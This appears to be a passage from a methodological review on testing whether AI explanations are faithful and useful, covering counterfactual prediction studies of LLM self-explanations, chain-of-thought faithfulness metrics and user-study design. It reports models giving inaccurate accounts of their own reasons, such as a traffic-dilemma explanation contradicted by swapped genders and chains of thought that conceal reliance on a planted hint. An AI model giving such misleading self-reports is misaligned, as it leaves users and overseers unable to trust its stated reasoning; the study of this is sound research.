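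The changed inputs have to be close to the original, or the test will measure something else. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and answers that the hummingbird is heavier. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the observer needs to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover. Inserting random words is also a problem because it produces inputs that nobody would write.

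Mayne and colleagues mostly avoided these problems by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. The seven datasets covered medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas, and every question had two possible answers. Five language models acted as observers.

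Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for traffic dilemmas.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An observer might learn from any sensible argument for the model's answer, even one the model didn't write. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gains for the three best models in each family were as follows.

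| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the last column, where models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own reasons that outsiders lack. Access to their own chain of thought could explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage.

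The middle columns matter at least as much to anyone who shows these explanations to users. Explanations from another model that knew only the question and the answer produced about nine-tenths of the gain. These borrowed explanations are not necessarily wrong, because two models that give the same answer may well weigh the evidence similarly. But a normalised gain of 30% is much weaker evidence that a model has reported its own reasons than it first appears.

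Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, a serious failure that the average doesn't show. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one traffic dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle against taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. By that principle, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same case.

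The two answers suggest that gender mattered, but they don't prove it. Each model answered each question only once, and a model that sometimes changes its answer at random can contradict a faithful explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of why they fell short of 100%.

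### Finding causes by editing prompts

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, which are less tidy than a choice between two diagnoses from a short list of facts. Its automated process, called CHIVE, first collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

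In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, because they imply the limits of a range, and tested this and other possible causes.

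| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | about 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | about 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Original names, surrounding code removed | about 93% |
| Original names, with a comment on what each number does | about 73% |

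The table supports a more precise explanation than "Gemma misread the code". The error depends largely on the two names appearing together, other names that suggest limits also cause it, and the surrounding code has little effect. Leave-one-out, which removes one name at a time, would have shown that each name mattered but not that a different pair could have a similar effect.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers for their tests, because many of the investigator's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the frequency moves by 15 points or less.

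### Whether reading the model's internals helps

Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test tools that read a model's internal activity. An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools. One answers questions about the internal activity, another describes it in prose, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, separates it into patterns.

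None of the tools helped the observer. For Gemma, its AUROC was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. AUROC is the chance that the observer gives a higher probability to an edit that works than to one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. The tools didn't help observers from OpenAI and Google either.

The prose tool's output often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. The observer found a statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools alter the model's internals, since that would come close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't cover methods that intervene in the model.

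### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five observers of different strengths. The explanations did not help the observers predict which edits would change the behaviour.

After training on the investigators' explanations, the models gave explanations that helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. Strong observers did worse because the models now made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. In a separate test with planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had affected its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model did not improve.

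Training the models to answer a narrower question worked better. When asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, including on a new source of conversations. They did not seem to be using self-knowledge, because a model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour just as well. Another drawback for users is that someone has to think of the right edit first, and a developer who has thought of it can simply run it.

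A model's stated reasons can be inaccurate even when it writes them before its answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and one chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

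### A test with people

Hong and Roth ran the prediction test with 28 people. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. The explanations covered 50 original questions, each changed in seven ways.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a difference this small could be due to chance. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing each question a second time, but the improvement in accuracy was far too small to justify it.

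The written comments help explain the gap. Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, but they could mislead when they included a convincing detail that did not affect the next answer. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth list this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

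Explanations helped language models much more than they helped people on the same kind of task. On average, the weaker of two model observers improved by about 31 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model observer matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. A good result with model observers therefore does not show that people will benefit.

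### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict, but they tested different things.

| | What the model did | Who made the predictions | Effect of self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Chose between two answers, mostly from short records | Five language models | Normalised gain of 11% to 37% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaved unexpectedly in open-ended conversations | Five language models | No gain before training, mixed results after |
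| Hong and Roth | Answered general knowledge questions | 28 people | Normalised gain of about 5%, much higher confidence |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record contains about ten facts, so an explanation that mentions age and chest pain shows an observer which of them to watch. In a long conversation, the cause of a model's behaviour could be almost anything, including the order of a list or the name of a variable. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was surprising, which favours causes that a sensible explanation would miss.

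The results also depend on how well observers can predict the model's behavior without an explanation. In the conversation study, strong observers could already predict many effects from the transcript, so an explanation had to add something new to improve their predictions. In the human study, the changed questions often raised conditions that the explanation had not covered.

Self-explanations therefore seem most useful when the model chooses between a few answers using a known set of facts. They seem least useful for explaining strange mistakes, which is awkward for product teams because users are especially likely to ask for a reason when an answer looks strange.

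### Metrics that score a chain of thought

Running many changed inputs takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to score a chain of thought directly. A common method removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C_{\setminus i})\bigr|$$

Here C is the chain of thought, T is its number of steps, a is the answer, and C∖i is the chain without step i. The idea is that a chain is more likely to be faithful if the answer depends on its steps.

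*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this score with people's judgements of 633 chains of thought. The score's AUROC was 0.349, which is worse than chance (0.5) and means it ranked an unfaithful chain above a faithful one about 65% of the time.

Their explanation is that a model that can solve a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing. Suppose such a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.93 when the tester removes each of three steps in turn. The score is the average drop, (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.03. Suppose another model cannot solve the problem but has taken the answer from a hint and written steps that lead to it. Removing a step may make it less likely to reach that answer, so the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.75. The score is then 0.35,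 which makes the rationalisation look far more faithful than the real solution.

The data fit this account. Among chains that reached the right answer, those that people judged faithful scored 0.230 on average, and those they judged to be rationalisations scored 0.405. Among chains that reached a wrong answer, the score was almost no help in identifying either kind.

The human labels need some caution because the annotators read the text but could not see the model's computation, so their judgements may partly reflect plausibility. They could probably also see whether the answer was right, and 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful in the full dataset led to wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the algorithmic metrics. A language model asked to judge the chains reached 0.782 on the full dataset, but it read the same text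 as the annotators and may flag the same features as suspicious.

Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on chains whose origin they knew. They took problems a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the chains that reached it without mentioning the hint. They compared these with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. The AUROC was again below 0.5 (0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other). They acknowledge that the test's design partly produces this result, because a model that can solve a problem unaided is less likely to need every written step.

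The step-removal score still measures whether the answer depends on the written steps, but that dependence doesn't prove that the steps describe the model's reasons accurately. In 2026, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva similarly tested faithfulness metrics on cases constructed so that the truth was known. According to Angdembay and colleagues, some metrics that alter the chain of thought did worse than chance in that test too.

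Looking inside the model does not necessarily produce a better metric. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal patterns active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. The overlap was generally high, but it did little to predict how much the shared patterns affected the answer. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-average effect. Some patterns that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

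*SIFT* (2026) sets two requirements for a detector of unfaithful reasoning. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit to the text doesn't affect faithfulness, and it should change when faithfulness changes. A team could test the first requirement by rewording a chain of thought, and the second with pairs of cases in which the team knows whether a hint affected the answer. A detector that fails either test isn't ready to be used to approve explanations for users.

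### A procedure for teams that show self-explanations

Suppose a lender's staff use a language model that recommends approving or refusing applications and gives its reasons. Before showing those reasons to staff, the team could test them as follows:

1. Save the exact text that staff will see. If the product shows a summary of the chain of thought, test the summary.
2. Choose cases from real use, including wrong and surprising recommendations, and keep these in a separate group so that the average doesn't hide them.
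3. Write the changed inputs before seeing any results. Some should change a reason that the explanation gives, such as the late payments. Others should change something that it leaves out, such as the applicant's name, the postcode or the order of the entries.
4. Run the model about 30 times on each original and changed input, and record how often it recommends refusal. A single run cannot separate an effect from random variation.
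5. Ask several observers to predict the model's most common recommendation for each changed input with no explanation, with the model's own explanation, and with another model's explanation of the same recommendation. Language models can do the first round, but people like the intended users should do the last.
6. Calculate the normalised gain for each group of cases, and count how often the explanation turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.
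7. Investigate the most misleading explanations by editing the prompt one detail at a time, then editing details together where they might interact.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

Suppose an observer makes 200 predictions and gets 140 right without an explanation, 158 with the model's own explanations and 152 with another model's. The normalised gains are 0.30 and 0.20. If the model's own explanations corrected 30 wrong predictions and made 12 right ones wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in accuracy is roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. These explanations probably help, but their lead of six correct predictions over the other model's is too small to show that the model has access to its own reasons. Confirming a difference that small would probably take more than a thousand predictions.

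With results like these, the team could label the text "arguments for this recommendation", but it should not present the text as the reason for the recommendation. The lender should not copy it into a credit denial notice either. Where the reason matters, the team can show a test result instead: "Without the late payments, the model recommended refusal in 4 of 30 runs, compared with 28 of 30 for the full application."

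## Designing a user test

Even after checking a SHAP chart against its model in all the ways described so far, a lender needs to test the chart with loan officers to find out whether they read it correctly. An officer looking at an accurate chart may still think the SHAP value of late payments is how much the score would fall if the applicant cleared them.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation marks. Asking users to predict the model's output is more informative, because someone who believes a false explanation should often predict wrongly. But if users predict poorly, the developer can't tell whether the explanation was false or users misread it. Testing the explanation against the model first helps to separate these two causes.

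Many researchers never test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and could confirm a test with people in only 128, or 0.7%. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because their search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" but not for "user study". Nauta and colleagues' smaller review found user evaluations in about one paper in five.

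The quality of the 128 tests is also a concern. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and many relied on questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels. The right level depends on what the developer wants to claim.

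| Level | What it involves | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users do the real task, or part of it | The claim is that the explanation helps with a particular job |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | The claim is more general, such as that people understand one format faster than another |
| Functionally grounded | A formal measure takes the place of people | Earlier user tests support the measure, the method is still immature, or testing people would be unethical |

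A developer might assume, for example, that a chart with five features is easier to understand than one with fifteen, and use the number of features as a formal measure. That is reasonable only if someone has shown that shorter charts help people with a similar task. The perturbation and known-answer tests also need no participants, but they can't replace a user test because they check only whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

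Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated five human studies with 14 language models and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because half of all possible rankings of three explanations would correlate positively with the human one.

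Kenny and colleagues present the method as a complement to user tests. It could help a team discard weak versions of an explanation before recruiting participants, but in Hong and Roth's study, model observers were a poor guide to people's predictions.

### Participants

Participants should resemble the intended users in whatever could affect the result, especially their knowledge of the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. The studies were large, averaging 309 participants, but people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on the AI. A test with crowd workers could therefore exaggerate how often experienced loan officers would accept a wrong output.

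Measuring participants' expertise is better than asking them to rate it. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online workers and found no evidence that the workers' ratings of their own skill were related to their performance. In a test with loan officers, a few practice cases without AI would measure each officer's starting skill more reliably than a self-rating.

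How participants are paid can affect how carefully they work. Shymanski and colleagues at first paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without a mistake, and found that people stopped being careful once they had made one. The researchers then deducted 20% of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake instead. Developers should also decide in advance whose answers to exclude, since excluding people after seeing the results can make it look as if there is an effect when there isn't.

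### The task

In **forward simulation**, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. A SHAP chart can reveal the answer because its values add up to the output. The developer can hide the total, or let participants learn from explained cases and then test them on new cases without explanations.

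In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants studied 20 reviews with the model's classifications, then predicted how it would classify 10 new ones. After seeing explanations, they predicted the same 10 again. Any improvement could come partly from practice, although the paper attributes it to the explanations alone. A control group that repeated the predictions without explanations would show how much practice contributes. Participants were also quite accurate the first time, which left little room for improvement. A small pilot can reveal this problem in time to choose harder cases.

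**Predicting a changed case.** Participants see a case explained, then predict the output after a stated change to it, as the observers did in the tests of self-explanations. This suits explanations for rejected applicants, who want to know what would happen if they cleared a debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people what they would have to change to get a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead had people predict the output for an edited case, because this is easier to run on a large scale.

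**Finding a fault.** The participant decides whether a model is fit for use. The developer needs one model with a confirmed fault, such as reliance on the made-up branch code described earlier, and one without that fault. If every model in the test is faulty, a participant who distrusts all models will get a perfect score.

**Making the real decision.** Loan officers approve or refuse past applications, and the developer compares their decisions with whether the borrowers repaid or defaulted. The test can only use applications from people who received a loan, because the others had nothing to repay. The results may therefore not apply to applicants whom the lender would have refused.

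Prediction tasks are easier to run than tests of real decisions, but their results may not apply to those decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. To explain its answer, it showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own answer.

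| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real decision: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy on the prediction task would have concluded that the explanations were equally good. If the developer had instead asked people which they preferred after the real decisions, the ingredient lists would have won, even though people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

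Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the recommendation. A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people thought aloud as they made real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations. Interviews are useful for other purposes, but participants shouldn't comment aloud while the developer is measuring their decisions.

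### Comparison groups

A test of real decisions needs at least three groups: one without AI, one that sees only the model's output, and one that sees the output with its explanation. Adding a placebo group makes the result much easier to interpret.

| Group | What participants see | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case | How well people decide alone |
| Output only | The case and the model's output | The effect of the output, by comparison with no AI |
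| Placebo | The output and an explanation with no true information about the model's reasons | The effect of receiving any explanation, by comparison with output only |
| Explanation | The output and the real explanation | The effect of the explanation's content, by comparison with the placebo |

The meal experiment shows why the output-only group is necessary. People without AI were right 46% of the time, people who saw only the AI's recommendation 68%, and people who also saw explanations 74%. Without the output-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6.

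The model's own accuracy is another useful comparison, and measuring it requires no participants. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so people who saw explanations did about as well as they would have by accepting every recommendation.

Participants' expectations can also affect the comparison with the no-AI group. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a news article from the research institute FCAI, describes an experiment in which people did better because they believed an AI was helping them. Comparisons among the groups that see the model's output are less likely to be affected, provided everyone hears the same description of the model.

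### Placebo and false explanations

A user test without a placebo explanation may measure persuasion. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from an experiment in which people waiting at a library photocopier were asked to let someone else go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

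Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations of how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was.

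| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | – | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row is a reason to be wary of questionnaires, because eight people said that text with no information had helped them understand the algorithm. The identical salad counts are much weaker evidence, because with ten people in each group, the true difference between placebo and real explanations could easily be 40 percentage points in either direction. All the participants also had a background in IT.

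An empty sentence is easy to write but may look different from the real explanation. For a SHAP chart, a closer match is the same chart with the feature names shuffled. If the real chart gives debt 40 points, late payments 20 and postcode 0, the false one could give postcode 40, debt 0 and late payments 20. Both have the same layout and total, so participants can't recognise the false chart by its appearance. If participants predict the model's output as well with the false chart as with the real one, they are not learning which features matter from the real chart.

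For a written explanation, the developer could use the text from a different case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written summaries of SHAP values with a placebo control. The summaries raised confidence without improving accuracy, and the control indicated that the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were two language models, so the finding is weak evidence about people.

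Placebo explanations do not always persuade people. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when shown plausible but unfaithful explanations than when shown none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used heatmaps with no information about the classifier as a control, and people were worse at predicting the classifier with these than with no heatmap. If a placebo makes people do worse, a useless explanation can look good by comparison, so people given an explanation should do better than both the placebo group and the output-only group.

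Shymanski and colleagues applied the same idea to learning. When a participant chose the wrong chess move, the program recommended the right one. The placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and the useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants then solved new puzzles, which tested whether they could use what they had learned.

A lender should show false explanations only in a test that can't affect real applicants, and should tell participants about them afterwards.

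### Measuring reliance

Overall accuracy does not show how people use the model. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose officers make 200 yes-or-no decisions, and the model is right in 140 of them. Each officer answers first alone, then again after seeing the model's output.

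| Officer's first answer | Model's output | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The officers accept 36 of the 60 wrong outputs, so over-reliance is 60%. They reject 21 of the 140 right ones, so under-reliance is 15%. Their reliance is appropriate in 143 of 200 decisions, or 71.5%. An officer who accepted every output would be right almost as often, in 70% of decisions, but would have an over-reliance of 100%.

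Even the over-reliance figure mixes two situations. In 20 of the 36 cases, the officer had already made the same mistake as the model, and in the other 16, the officer gave up a right answer. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that leave out the cases where the officer and the model agreed from the start. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the model is wrong, here 24/40 = 60%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they correct when the model is right, here 29/50 = 58%.

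These measures require an answer from each participant before they see the AI's, which 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected. But asking for that first answer can change the result. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. If the lender's software shows the model's output immediately, at least some of the test should also show it immediately.

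When a task has more than two possible answers, a user can reject a wrong output and still choose a wrong answer, so the developer should count rejected wrong outputs and right answers separately. Results can also differ between groups of users, which an overall average would hide. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) defines overtrust as switching to a wrong suggestion. It reports that text explanations led to overtrust at a rate of 73.3% among people without AI experience and 36.9% among those with it.

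Stated trust is a poor substitute for any of these counts. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people's trust ratings correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. In the nutrition study, nine people in the placebo group said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, but only four chose the salad. Even a perfect correlation would not show that trust was deserved, because following the AI more often is harmful when the AI is wrong.

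### Revealing the output and the explanation separately

A developer with few participants can measure the effect of an AI's output and the effect of its explanation on the same people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 master's students. The students solved puzzles by finding the picture that completed a pattern. For each puzzle, they answered and rated their confidence three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a heatmap or a paragraph written by a language model.

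| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

In Cohen and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. If the researchers had shown the answer and explanation together, they might have credited the explanation with an accuracy gain of nearly 12 percentage points that came from the answer. They also checked whether the explanation helped people notice the AI's mistakes. In the cases they analysed where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation.

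The design has weaknesses that a developer can reduce. By the third stage, people have committed to an answer twice and may be reluctant to change it. Their confidence might also rise after a third look at the puzzle, whatever they are shown. Giving a random half of participants a placebo at the third stage would separate the explanation's effect from that of a third look. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance, so they interpret the lack of improvement cautiously.

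### How many people the test needs

Suppose officers who see only the model's output are right 60% of the time, and the lender wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent answers in each group is

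$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.21)}{0.01}\approx 353$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Asking each officer to judge 20 cases would seem to reduce this to 18 officers. But answers from one person tend to resemble one another, because some people are more careful or more trusting than others. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ and each person gives m answers, the lender has to multiply the total by

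$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times 0.1=2.9$$

With a correlation of 0.1, each group therefore needs about 353 × 2.9 = 1,024 answers, or 52 officers, for a total of 208 officers across four groups. If each officer reviewed 40 cases, a group would still need 44 officers, and no number of cases would bring this below 36. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

Smaller effects take many more officers to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would require 213 officers per group. Over-reliance is also harder to measure than overall accuracy, because only the cases where the model is wrong count. If the model is wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50% takes about 108 officers per group. The lender could include more wrong outputs, but officers might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

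The analysis has to allow for the same correlation. A common choice is a mixed-effects model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{group}}+u_{\text{person}}+w_{\text{case}}$$

The term β_group is the effect of the comparison group. The other terms account for some people being better than others and some cases being harder. The case term matters if the lender wants to apply the result beyond the 20 applications in the test.

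Leaving out the person term can make a result look much more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.02, but their test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2. They repeated the experiment and again found a significant effect. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation accounted for repeated answers, so it does not have this problem.

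A result that is not significant doesn't show that an explanation is useless, so the lender should also decide which differences are too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues set this range at roughly 5 percentage points either way. Their test did not find that summaries plus the underlying data improved accuracy compared with a prediction alone. But there was only a 35% probability that the effect fell within that range, so the test could not rule out a benefit.

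Many published evaluations are much smaller than these calculations require. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026), five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5. The highest score was for how well the main features fitted clinical experience, which measures plausibility. The lowest was for how easy the summary chart was to interpret, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 4.7. The survey had no comparison group, and the clinicians made no decisions using the explanations.

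Algeffari and colleagues call the survey preliminary and say it is not evidence of clinical benefit. Its most useful result may be an endocrinologist's warning that clinicians without training in data science could mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. A larger test could check for this mistake by asking clinicians how much a patient's chance of remission would change if one feature changed.

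## What explanations have done to users' decisions

A team running its own user test should expect explanations to have a small effect on the accuracy of users' decisions. In earlier experiments, people generally made better decisions with a model's help than without it, but explanations added little to that benefit.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each, people chose from a fixed set of answers, and separate groups worked with and without explanations.

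Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across people. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| Output with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Gain for these loan officers |
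|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| The model's output alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

Only the second row measures what the explanation adds. In an earlier meta-analysis of just nine articles, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, based on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whom they excluded afterwards. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in low-risk experiments (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones (0.11 to 0.45). Leaving out the high-risk experiments lowered the overall average to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no help did not show this pattern.

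The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, and explanations that show similar examples had one of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output, averaged −0.02. The intervals for the last two types were wide, so these types may still be more or less useful than feature attributions. Haag could not test whether more accurate explanations helped more, because too few experiments reported the information needed.

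A single team has almost no chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. For 80% power, it would need

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.09^2}\approx 1{,}936$$

people in each group. With 50 people per group, the test has 80% power only for effects of about 0.56 or more. If a test that small does find a significant gain, the true gain is probably smaller, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

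### Eight versions of SHAP on the same screen

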